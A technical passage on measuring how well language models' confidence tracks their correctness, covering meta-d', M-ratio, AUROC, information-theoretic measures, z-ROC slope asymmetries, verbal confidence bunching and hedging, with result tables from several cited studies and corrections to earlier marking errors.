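Servajean and Servajean used meta-$d'$ on three newer models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models saw one sentence at a time and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The positive-or-negative task had 20,000 sentences, and the other two had 10,000 each.

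| Task | Model | Type-1 $d'$ | Meta-$d'$ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Tone | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Tone | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
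| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87 and rises with its $d'$, while its M-ratio hardly changes, so its confidence seems to reflect a similar share of the available evidence in all three tasks. The two measures can also rank results differently. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on tone than Mistral has on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

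The better measure depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to improve a model's confidence can use the M-ratio to see how much it could improve. A user who needs to find the wrong answers in one particular task learns more from the AUROC, because evidence the model never had cannot help them. Some of the AUROCs are also low because the models used the full five-point scale only in the tone task. When a model uses fewer levels, the plot has fewer points and loses more area between them.

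All nine ratios are reliably below 1. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns that such a result does not necessarily mean evidence was lost, because inconsistent use of the rating scale can also lower the ratio. Mixing easy and hard items can raise it, and real sentences surely vary in difficulty, so the differences between the models are easier to interpret than any one model's distance from 1.

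Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models changed their criterion when the risks changed. They left out the confidence question and, in some runs, told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks. On speech or writing, its criterion was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 when one answer was risky and 1.00 when the other was. DeepSeek's criterion moved less in the same task, from 0.05 to −0.43 with the first warning and to 0.23 with the second. Mistral's moved from 0.17 to −0.27 with one warning but did not change measurably with the other. Most of the remaining shifts were also away from the risky answer, though several were small.

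This was the type-1 criterion, which determines the answer a model gives. The experiment did not test whether a warning makes models more careful about claiming an answer is right. Servajean and Servajean suggest varying the stated risk in a test where models can abstain, which would come closer to testing this. The warnings sometimes changed sensitivity too. GPT-5's $d'$ on the missing-"the" task differed by about 40 per cent between one of the warnings and no warning, so a prompt meant to adjust a model's caution may also change how well it does the task.

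### Open questions and the information measure

Meta-$d'$ needs a task with two kinds of item and one answer for each. "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has many possible answers, so there is no type-1 $d'$ to divide meta-$d'$ by. If a researcher instead treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item and confidence as the response, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli did this in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and later withdrew the results. The differences between the models' ratios had almost exactly followed differences in how widely their confidence was spread on correct and incorrect answers. Servajean and Servajean accept that researchers can relabel answers this way in practice, but caution that some of the method's assumptions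 may then fail.

Cacioli's replacement comes from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, and asks how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy. With base accuracy $a$, it is

$$U(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. (The usual symbol is $H$, which here already means the hit rate.) It is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and 0 when all or none are. The mutual information between correctness and confidence is the entropy at the start minus the average entropy left once the confidence is known, and the measure divides this by the entropy at the start:

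$$\text{normalised information} = \frac{U(a) - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,U(a_j)}{U(a)}.$$

For the invented model with four percentages, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.971 bits. Knowing the percentage reduces this to 0.823 bits on average, a drop of 0.148 bits, or 15 per cent. Model A's confidence removes none of the uncertainty, and Model B's removes all of it.

This measure works for any kind of question and assumes no bell curves, but unlike the M-ratio, it does not adjust for how much evidence the model had, because it only divides by entropy. Dayan proposed a second version that does adjust for this, by dividing by the information that a standard observer with the same $d'$ would provide, but open questions have no $d'$. The two versions can give very different results. In a two-choice example from *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, the ratings provide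 0.14 bits, which is 2.5 times what the standard observer would provide but only 16 per cent of the entropy. With either version, a model that was consistently less confident in its correct answers could score as well as one that was consistently more confident in them, so the AUROC is still needed to tell them apart.

### A result that came from the marking

Cacioli applied the measure to four small open-weight models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens), for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence from token probabilities and sorted it into eight levels.

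The second version of the study, which introduced the information measure, reported that on TriviaQA, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was about its mistakes. Ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by this measure, a rank correlation of −1.00. A plausible explanation was that a better model's remaining errors are near-misses and therefore harder to detect.

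The cause was mostly the marking. A program had accepted an answer if its text was at least 85 per cent similar to one on a list of accepted answers. A reply such as "The award went to Sugeno in 2010" would fail against "Sugeno", because most of its text doesn't match. When people marked 1,200 answers by hand, they found that the program had marked wrong 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. Models that wrote longer answers had lost more marks.

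In the third version, dated July 2026, the program also marks an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer word for word. Its agreement with the human markers rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and it marked few incorrect answers as correct. The table shows the changes on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy, old marking | Accuracy, new marking | Normalised information, old marking | Normalised information, new marking |
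|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3 instruction-tuned | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral had seemed to be the least accurate model and the one with the most informative confidence. With the new marking, it ranks second lowest on accuracy and third of four on how informative its confidence is. The rank correlation between the two measures weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, since random rankings would produce a correlation at least that negative one time in six. Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and self-knowledge trade off.

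Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 when Cacioli corrected the marking errors, so the errors had made its confidence look better than it was. If the program had failed correct answers at random, it would have put confident answers among the incorrect ones and lowered the AUROC. The wrongly failed answers must therefore have tended to have lower confidence than the correct answers that passed. Longer answers may have less predictable wording, in which case their length would both lower Mistral's confidence and make the program more likely to fail them.

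Other results held up. The most informative model's confidence still removed about twice as much uncertainty about whether its answers were right as the least informative model's did. However, normalised information ranked the models exactly as the AUROC did, so it added little to the comparison. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy in all four models but barely changed the information in three of them, so a model's accuracy can fall while its ability to tell right answers from wrong stays about the same. The exception was the Llama-3 base model, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

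### Checks before trusting a measurement

Automatic marking needs checking by hand for each model separately, because error rates that differ between models can make the models appear to differ in self-knowledge when they do not. The new program has not removed this risk. A further check of seven models found that 18 per cent of the answers it still marked wrong were correct, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for the worst-affected model as for the least affected. Small differences between the models in the table may therefore disappear with more accurate marking.

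In a limited sample, even meaningless confidence seems to carry some information, because accuracy will differ slightly between confidence levels by chance. To correct for this, Cacioli used a permutation test, shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, recalculating the information each time and subtracting this chance level from the real result. All four models were clearly above chance.

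A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with different questions. Cacioli drew 2,000 new samples from the answers, with repeats allowed, and took the middle 95 per cent of the results. For Mistral, this gave a range of 0.189 to 0.226 with the new marking. The old estimate of 0.328 is far outside that range, which shows that an interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for mistakes in the marking. Small tests give much wider intervals. For the invented model with 100 answers and an AUROC of 0.75, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.66 to 0.84.

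Results by subject can differ greatly from the total. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. Gemma-2's confidence removed 8 per cent of the uncertainty there and 28 per cent on popular culture, compared with 15 per cent overall. Leaving subjects out can also mislead. In the second version of the study, which covered only four subjects, arts and literature was the strongest for every model, but this was no longer true once Cacioli added popular culture and sport.

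Rahnev compared 17 measures on six large datasets of people making two-choice visual judgements and found that none was good in every respect. All 17 correctly fell when he corrupted a few per cent of the confidence ratings. But the AUROC and meta-$d'$ rose steeply when the task became easier, and both rose somewhat when people used higher ratings. The M-ratio depended much less on difficulty, and Rahnev still considers it a good default, but it becomes unstable when $d'$ is below about 1. Most of the measures apply only to two-choice tasks. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues' *metasignal* (2026), a free program that calculates all 17, is also limited to such tasks.

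Rahnev also found that people's M-ratios had low reliability from one day to another. Even with 400 trials a day, it was only 0.42, where 1 would mean that the differences between people stayed exactly the same. People have good and bad days, so a model with fixed parameters may be steadier. Still, he recommends using more than one measure, and at least 400 trials when comparing individuals. A hospital choosing between two models has good reason to do both.

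## Testing the low and high ends of the confidence scale separately

The AUROC covers the whole confidence scale, so it cannot show whether a model's lowest confidence is better evidence of failure than its highest confidence is of success. A lenient or strict criterion for claiming success can create such a difference by itself. But if confidence varies more on correct answers than on incorrect ones, or the reverse, part of the difference remains even at the neutral criterion. That part comes from the unequal variation rather than from the model's readiness to claim success.

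### Bell curves of unequal width

Suppose the confidence of incorrect answers follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the confidence of correct answers follows one centred on $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The likelihood ratio for success at a confidence level $x$ is the height of the correct curve there divided by the height of the incorrect curve. Its logarithm is

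$$\ln LR(x) = \ln\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_c} + \frac{x^2}{2\sigma_i^2} - \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}.$$

With equal widths, the two $x^2$ terms cancel and leave a straight line. The evidence of success then strengthens without limit as confidence rises, as does the evidence of failure as confidence falls.

With unequal widths, the $x^2$ terms leave a parabola, which has a highest or lowest point. Setting the slope of the parabola to zero puts this point at

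$$x^* = \frac{\mu\,\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_c^2},$$

and substituting it back gives the extreme value

$$\ln LR(x^*) = \ln s + \frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_c^2)}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_c}.$$

If confidence varies more among incorrect answers, $s$ is above 1 and the extreme is a maximum, so evidence for success has an upper limit, while evidence for failure does not. The wider curve has longer tails in both directions, so some incorrect answers get even the highest confidence, while almost no correct answers get the lowest. If confidence varies more among correct answers, $s$ is below 1 and the limit applies to evidence for failure instead, because some correct answers get very low confidence. Answers with very high confidence are then nearly always correct. A forecast based on a threshold pools many confidence levels, so it can't exceed the limit either.

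To estimate $s$, a researcher plots $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for every threshold. This plot is called the z-ROC. If the bell-curve model is right, the points lie on the line

$$z(H) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma_c} + s\,z(F),$$

so the slope of the line is the ratio of the widths. The ROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, and stretching or squeezing the scale leaves it unchanged. "Width" therefore means the width on a scale that makes both curves bell-shaped, which may differ from the raw spread of the model's probabilities.

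When the widths differ, $d'$ no longer has a single standard deviation to use as its unit. The usual replacement is $d_a$, the distance between the centres divided by the square root of the average of the two variances. In terms of $d_a$ and $s$, the extreme value is

$$\ln LR(x^*) = \ln s + \frac{d_a^2\,(1+s^2)}{4(s^2-1)}.$$

### Opposite asymmetries in two small models

The corrected version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reports both quantities for four small open-weight models answering TriviaQA questions, with confidence based on token probabilities. The last two columns below are derived from the study's slopes, $d_a$ values and accuracies, not reported in it. They treat the most confident eighth of each model's answers as success forecasts and the least confident eighth as failure forecasts. Using equal shares removes most of the effect of the criterion.

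| Model | z-ROC slope | $d_a$ | Likelihood ratio for success, top eighth | Likelihood ratio for failure, bottom eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 1.18 | 1.47 | 10 | 35 |
| Gemma-2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3 instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 1.35 | 21 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 1.12 | 20 | 4 |

The Llama-3 base model's confidence is better evidence when it is low. About 97 per cent of the answers in its bottom eighth by confidence would be wrong, and about 90 per cent of those in its top eighth would be right. Mistral's confidence is better evidence when it is high, since about 76 per cent of its bottom eighth would be wrong and 96 per cent of its top eighth would be right. Gemma-2's curves are almost equally wide, and its two ratios are almost equal. The small gap between the ratios arises mainly because the model gets more than half of the questions right.

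The unrounded figures for the Llama-3 base model, a slope of 1.182 and a $d_a$ of 1.472, limit the evidence for success to about 31 to 1. The model gets 48 per cent of the questions right, so an answer could have at most a 97 per cent chance of being right. Mistral's slope of 0.779 and $d_a$ of 1.123 limit the evidence for failure to about 4.7 to 1. Mistral gets 56 per cent right, so an answer could be at most about 79 per cent likely to be wrong, however low the model's confidence.

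These ceilings are also derived here from the published slopes, and they are much less certain than the ratios in the table. The study divided each model's answers into eight equal groups, so its outermost thresholds were the edges of the top and bottom eighths. The ratios use those thresholds, but the ceilings lie beyond them. For the Llama-3 base model, the ceiling is about 4 standard deviations above the centre of the correct answers, and only 1 correct answer in 40,000 would have such high confidence. Mistral's ceiling is less extreme, about 2 standard deviations below the centre of the incorrect answers, but the study grouped answers that low with the rest of the bottom eighth.

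The formula also has the strange implication that the trend reverses past the ceiling. The Llama-3 base model's answers would become less likely to be right if it became even more confident, and Mistral's least confident answers would be better than slightly more confident ones. The real curve may well level off instead. The study found that accuracy rose from each quarter of the confidence scale to the next in every model, but quarters are too broad to show what happens in the tails. The good fit of the straight lines doesn't settle the matter either, because a line fits almost any smoothly rising set of seven points well.

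When the slope is close to 1, the ratio has no practical ceiling. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 has a calculated ceiling of about 110 to 1 for failure, but that ceiling occurs at a confidence level more than 6 standard deviations below the centre of its incorrect answers. Gemma-2's ceiling for success is above 50 million to 1. For these models, the ratios at thresholds a user might choose are more informative.

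### How the same data gave opposite slopes

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier analysis of largely the same data, studied three of the four models (all but Gemma-2) on the same two question sets at the same seven temperatures. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations, including every one for the Llama-3 base model, meaning that confidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. By that analysis, high confidence should be the strongest evidence from all three models.

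Between the two analyses, Cacioli changed the way answers were grouped by confidence, the fitting method and, in the latest version, the way answers were marked. The slopes below are for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Line through 20 equal-width groups | Maximum likelihood, 20 equal-width groups | Line through 8 equal-sized groups, old marking | Line through 8 equal-sized groups, new marking |
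|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3 instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first two columns both come from the earlier analysis, so the conflict over the Llama-3 base model was already there. Maximum likelihood and the line fitted to the z-ROC gave different results for which curve was wider, even though both used the same answers and the same marks. Maximum likelihood finds the bell curves that make the observed counts most probable, so a group with few answers has little influence. Fitting a line to the z-ROC gives every threshold the same weight, however few answers lie near it.

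The line in the earlier analysis was probably too flat because the analysis divided the confidence scale into 20 intervals of equal width, and some of them contained very few answers. The analysis also adjusted the counts to keep any rate from reaching exactly 100 per cent, which limited how high the hit rate could go. When the threshold is very low, nearly every correct answer already lies above it, so the hit rate can barely rise while the false-alarm rate still can, and this flattens the line. Groups with equal numbers of answers avoid the problem, and with them the fitted line agrees with the maximum-likelihood result for the Llama-3 base model.

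Errors in marking the answers cannot explain this model's change of direction, since correcting them only moved its slope from 1.179 to 1.182. The correction matters much more for Mistral. It moved Mistral's slope only from 0.81 to 0.78, but it lowered $d_a$ from 1.48 to 1.12, which reduces the calculated ceiling on evidence for failure from about 17:1 to 4.7:1. On Natural Questions, the other question set, it raised Mistral's slope from 0.64 to 0.87.

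The direction of each asymmetry looks more reliable than its size. Mistral and the instruction-tuned Llama-3 have slopes below 1 in every analysis, and the Llama-3 base model's slope is above 1 in every analysis except the line through sparse groups. The four models' corrected slopes are in the same order on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but Gemma-2's is 1.01 on TriviaQA and 1.18 on Natural Questions. Testing one of these models on a single question set could therefore miss an asymmetry that appears on another.

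### Why one kind of answer might vary more

Cacioli suggests that correct answers vary more in confidence because a model knows some facts very well and others barely, while its incorrect answers are best guesses with middling confidence. This would explain a slope below 1. The Llama-3 base model needs a different explanation. Perhaps its errors include both near-random guesses and common falsehoods that it learned thoroughly, which would make its confidence in incorrect answers vary widely.

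Tasks with two possible answers provide a more precise reason to expect a difference. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images on simple visual tasks, such as choosing the patch with the higher contrast. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores (logits) that the model gave the two answers, before those scores were turned into probabilities. They varied the difficulty of the images and, at each level, irrelevant details such as the exact position of the patches.

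On easier images, Qwen 2.5 7B had a larger gap when it answered correctly and a smaller gap when it made an error. Plotting confidence against ease gives two diverging lines, a pattern known as a folded X. This pattern makes sense if the model compares noisy evidence with a boundary between the two answers. On an easy image, the evidence usually falls far on the correct side. An error can happen only if some irrelevant detail pushes the evidence across the boundary, and the evidence rarely ends up far past it.

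In a test that mixes easy and hard images, correct answers would then range from doubtful to very confident, while errors would stay near the boundary. High confidence would be strong evidence of success, but low confidence would be weaker evidence of failure, because many correct answers on hard images would also have low confidence.

On two-choice questions, there is a limit to the evidence for failure that does not depend on bell curves. If a model always picks the answer that its evidence makes more probable, that answer has at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. The odds of failure can therefore never exceed 1 to 1. At a base accuracy of 90 per cent, they start at 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio for failure cannot be above 9. With $k$ options and a base accuracy $a$, the limit is

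$$LR_{\text{failure}} \le (k-1)\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Open questions have so many possible answers that this limit hardly matters. A model might think its best guess at an award winner is only 2 per cent likely to be right, so it could be almost certain when it forecasts failure. Testing failure forecasts on multiple-choice questions may therefore underestimate how informative they can be on open ones. Models can exceed the limit if they use their evidence badly, for example by confidently picking a wrong answer that their own evidence makes less probable than another option.

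The folded X may not extend to harder tasks. Kumaran and colleagues found it in three visual tasks and a memory-based one. They did not find it in complex visual reasoning, although the logit gap still predicted which answers were correct in that task. It is also unclear how similar recalling an award winner is to comparing the contrast of two patches.

### When stated confidence bunches at the top

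Verbal confidence is harder to test at both ends because models use few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 per cent of the total. Most of these common ratings were round numbers near the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68 per cent of questions.

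A user can't set a stricter threshold for predicting success than the highest number on the scale. When Gemini gave a confidence of 100, it was right 83 per cent of the time on general knowledge, compared with 82 per cent overall. On misconceptions, it was right 75 per cent of the time at 100 and 70 per cent overall. The likelihood ratios are about 1.07 and 1.29, so a confidence of 100 barely changes the odds that an answer is right. Because so many answers received 100, part of the ROC curve is also missing. On the misconception questions, the first point after the bottom-left corner already has a hit rate of about 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 58 per cent, and no threshold gives a point in between.

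However, at least one of the study's published figures must be wrong. The study reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but so many incorrect answers were tied at a confidence of 100 that the AUROC could not be above about 0.64 on any of the three question sets, even if the lower confidence numbers ranked the remaining answers perfectly. The exact ratios are therefore less reliable than the general finding that stated confidence bunches together, which other work supports.

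*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) found even stronger bunching in seven smaller models. On 524 TriviaQA questions, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more to 92 per cent of their answers on average. Two never gave a confidence below 50. The other five did so for only 1 to 5 per cent of their incorrect answers, so treating a confidence below 50 as a prediction of failure would miss nearly all their failures.

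The models' AUROCs were still between 0.53 and 0.68, slightly better than chance. In most of the models, this came from the few answers below the usual top values. The model with the strongest bunching gave 97 per cent of its answers a confidence of at least 95, which would leave about 17 of 524 answers to show whether lower confidence means anything. Confidence gives almost no way to tell apart the many answers at the top of the scale. Lower values might separate right answers from wrong ones well, but too few answers received them to check. A z-ROC slope calculated from such data would depend mostly on a handful of answers.

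Changing the confidence scale helps a little. Dai and Wang got better results with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100 for all seven models they tested, the original six and a smaller Llama-3. For example, the efficiency ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than 0 to 20 for every model. Dai and Wang call their measure meta-$d'$, but they calculated it from the type-2 hit rate and false-alarm rate at one high threshold at a time, without fitting an ideal observer's ratings as Maniscalco and Lau do. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on which side of that threshold the numbers a model uses most often fall.

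When the lowest permitted number was 60, models crowded even closer to 100 instead of spreading their answers over the new range. They also kept choosing round numbers when the limits were unusual. On a scale from 0 to 73, at least 71 per cent of the numbers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model went well outside the permitted range in 21 per cent of its answers.

Replacing numbers with words can fail for a different reason. Cacioli tried ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the accuracy of five of the seven models fell below 5 per cent. The instructions asked for a classification of "the answer above" before the model had given one, which may have led models to classify instead of answering. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the answer first and then asking for the rating separately. With any scale, they should count how many correct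 and incorrect answers received each rating before comparing the two ends.

### Rating a forecast of failure

In a two-choice task, response-specific meta-$d'$ splits the trials by the answer the observer chose and estimates meta-$d'$ separately for each group. When a model labels sentences as positive or negative in tone, for instance, the measure shows whether its confidence is more informative about its "positive" labels or its "negative" ones. Each group includes both high and low confidence, so the measure usually doesn't test the two ends of the confidence scale separately. A higher value for "negative" labels would not show whether low confidence predicts failure better than high confidence predicts success.

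The measure fits this question only if the forecast is the first judgement. A researcher could ask a model to predict whether it will get a question right, then separately ask how sure it is of that prediction. The two possible forecasts are "I will succeed" and "I will fail", and the model's result on the question shows which was correct. The confidence rating is the type-2 judgement, because it concerns whether the forecast will come true.

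In the first example in this report, the model predicted failure 22 times and was right 16 times. Suppose it gave high confidence to 12 of the 16 correct forecasts and 2 of the 6 wrong ones. The area under the type-2 ROC for failure forecasts is then $(1 + 12/16 - 2/6)/2$, or 0.71. The model also predicted success 78 times and was right 54 times. If it gave high confidence to 36 of the 54 correct forecasts and 12 of the 24 wrong ones, the area for success forecasts is 0.58. Its confidence would then be better at separating correct forecasts from wrong ones when it predicts failure, even though both kinds of forecast come true at similar rates, 73 and 69 per cent.

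This design also makes it possible to calculate a type-1 $d'$ for open questions, because every forecast is now a choice between two answers. But the rating must come from a separate signal from the forecast. If the researcher derives both from a single percentage, counting anything above 50 as a forecast of success and using the distance from 50 as the rating, the M-ratio is uninformative again, for the reason that led Cacioli to withdraw the earlier results.

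### How people judge presence and absence

Psychologists have used this kind of split to study how people judge whether something is present. People are generally more confident when they report seeing something than when they report seeing nothing, and their confidence is a better guide to whether they are right. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, measured the difference in 105 people who briefly saw either visual noise or a faint striped pattern in noise. The area under the type-2 ROC was 0.75 for "present" answers and 0.68 for "absent" ones. If a claim of success resembles "present" and a claim of failure resembles "absent", this suggests that a model's confidence should also be more informative when it claims success.

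A difference in the widths of the evidence distributions can explain the human result. Evidence often varies more on trials with a pattern than on trials without one. A z-ROC slope below 1 indicates this, and the median slope in this experiment was 0.86. People answer "absent" when the evidence is weak. If the distribution for trials with a pattern is wide, some of those trials produce as little evidence as trials without one, so people miss the pattern. Mistral's correct answers may extend into its lowest confidence levels in the same way.

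Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues tested this account in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (2020). They hid pictures of animals either by scrambling them or by showing them intact shortly after another target, when people often fail to notice them. Accuracy was about 70 per cent in both cases. The average slope was 0.87 for scrambled pictures and 1.11 for intact ones. People's confidence in "no animal" answers was more informative when the pictures were intact, but there was no measurable difference for "animal" answers.

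Simulations by Kellij and colleagues produced the same pattern. Widening the curve for trials with an animal made confidence less informative for "no" answers, with little change for "yes" answers. The experimental evidence is weaker, because the difference for "no" answers only just reached statistical significance and curves of equal width fitted the data from many of the 35 participants well enough.

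The slope also may not explain the asymmetry, because researchers calculate both from the same confidence ratings. Maniscalco and Lau showed in simulations that equal-width curves can also give a slope different from 1 if people rate one kind of answer less accurately. In the striped-pattern experiment, people with a more unequal slope tended to have a larger asymmetry (a correlation of 0.64), but the two could be measuring the same thing. Kellij and colleagues suggest using rewards to shift people's criterion, measuring the slope from the resulting choices instead of from ratings, and checking whether it predicts the asymmetry in confidence. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by varying the stated penalty for a wrong answer.

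The human advantage for "present" judgments does not extend to every kind of absence. Mazor and colleagues tested six other pairs of images in which one image had a feature the other lacked or broke a familiar expectation. They predicted that confidence would be more informative when people reported the feature as present, but after allowing for bias, none of the six pairs showed this advantage. With the letters C and O, confidence was more informative when people answered O, the opposite of the prediction. If the effect does not carry over from a faint pattern to a gap in a letter, it is a weak basis for predicting what a language model will do.

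A model's incorrect answers also differ from the trials in the human experiments where no pattern was shown. The model wrote those answers because it assigned them a high probability, and some come from strong but mistaken associations. In the human experiments, the researcher decides before each trial whether to show the pattern, but the correctness of a model's answer depends on what the model wrote.

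The comparison has somewhat more support on questions with many possible answers. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, studied why people's confidence follows the evidence for their chosen answer more closely than the evidence against it. With two possibilities, a rational observer would weigh both equally. With $k$ equally plausible beforehand, confidence in the chosen answer $a$ should be

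$$c = \frac{e^{m x_a}}{e^{m x_1} + e^{m x_2} + \dots + e^{m x_k}},$$

where $x_j$ is the evidence for possibility $j$ and $m$ is the strength of the signal. If the evidence for all the rivals is equal, confidence responds $k-1$ times as strongly to a small change in the evidence for the chosen answer as to the same change in the evidence for any one rival. With ten possibilities, that is nine times as strongly.

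Confidence of this kind works like detection, because it depends mainly on whether one answer stands out. Language models calculate token probabilities with a formula of the same form, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so their confidence on open questions may work like detection too. Kozyra and colleagues explain what confidence responds to, but their formula does not determine whether correct or incorrect answers vary more. The Llama-3 base model and Mistral both use a formula of this form, yet their slopes lie on opposite sides of 1.

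## Reading stated confidence, hedges and token probabilities

Most people who use a language model see its confidence only as a hedge, or as a percentage if they ask for one. Two recent studies, one of hedges and one of percentages, publish enough detail to work out how reliable these signals are at high and low confidence separately. Most other studies report only a single AUROC for the whole scale.

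### Hedges in ordinary answers

Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. A hedge therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 for failure (24.7/11.1), and the absence of a hedge has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for success (88.9/75.3).

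Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent of unhedged answers and 44 per cent of all answers. A hedge therefore raises the probability of an error by 20 percentage points, while an unhedged answer is only 4 points more likely to be right than the average answer. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors.

Hedges were rare enough to explain this gap, appearing in only 17 per cent of the answers. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, models with the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion would have a ratio of about 1.5 for both forecasts. Because 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge, the ratio for success could not have been above 1/0.753, or 1.33, even if the models had never hedged a right answer. The models may still be better at recognising one kind of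 answer, but a single pair of rates can't show this, since equal-width curves fit any such pair.

A second threshold would help, and the coding has a separate level for assertive wording, but only about 11 wrong answers fell into it. Splitting the answers into hedged and unhedged gives an AUROC of 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for all three levels, so assertive wording was no sign that an answer was right.

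Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones less well when the question was incomplete. On complete questions, the models hedged 22.3 per cent of wrong answers and 8.2 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 2.7. On incomplete questions, the figures were 27.3 and 16.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. Hedged answers were wrong about 64 per cent of the time in both cases, because the models' higher error rate on incomplete questions offset the lower ratio. Unhedged answers were wrong 35 per cent of the time on complete questions and 49 per cent on incomplete ones. So a user who leaves out a detail may get an unhedged answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

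These figures depend on two raters' judgements about wording. The raters agreed only moderately at first (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and fully after rereading the definitions and recoding the wording. The models also differed in how often they hedged their wrong answers, with Gemma 4 31B at 39 per cent and Nemotron 3 Super below 18 per cent.

### Percentages from models that search documents

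Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models as agents, which work through a task in steps using software tools. The agents searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. The folder held only the documents they needed in one condition, and also held many irrelevant ones in the other.

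With the fuller folder, the agents gave 72 per cent of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or above, and 9 per cent a confidence below 50. Sánchez also lists each model's accuracy by confidence level, and the table below adds up the results for the six models. Overall, 77 per cent of these answers were right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 564 | 85% | 1.7 for success |
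| 80–89 | 95 | 64% | 1.9 for failure |
| 60–79 | 39 | 41% | 4.8 for failure |
| Below 60 | 25 | 4% | about 80 for failure |

Even a confidence of 85 is evidence of failure here, because answers in that range were right less often than average. A confidence below 60 is very strong evidence of failure, but the ratio is unreliable because only one of those 25 answers was right. If two had been right, the ratio would be about 39.

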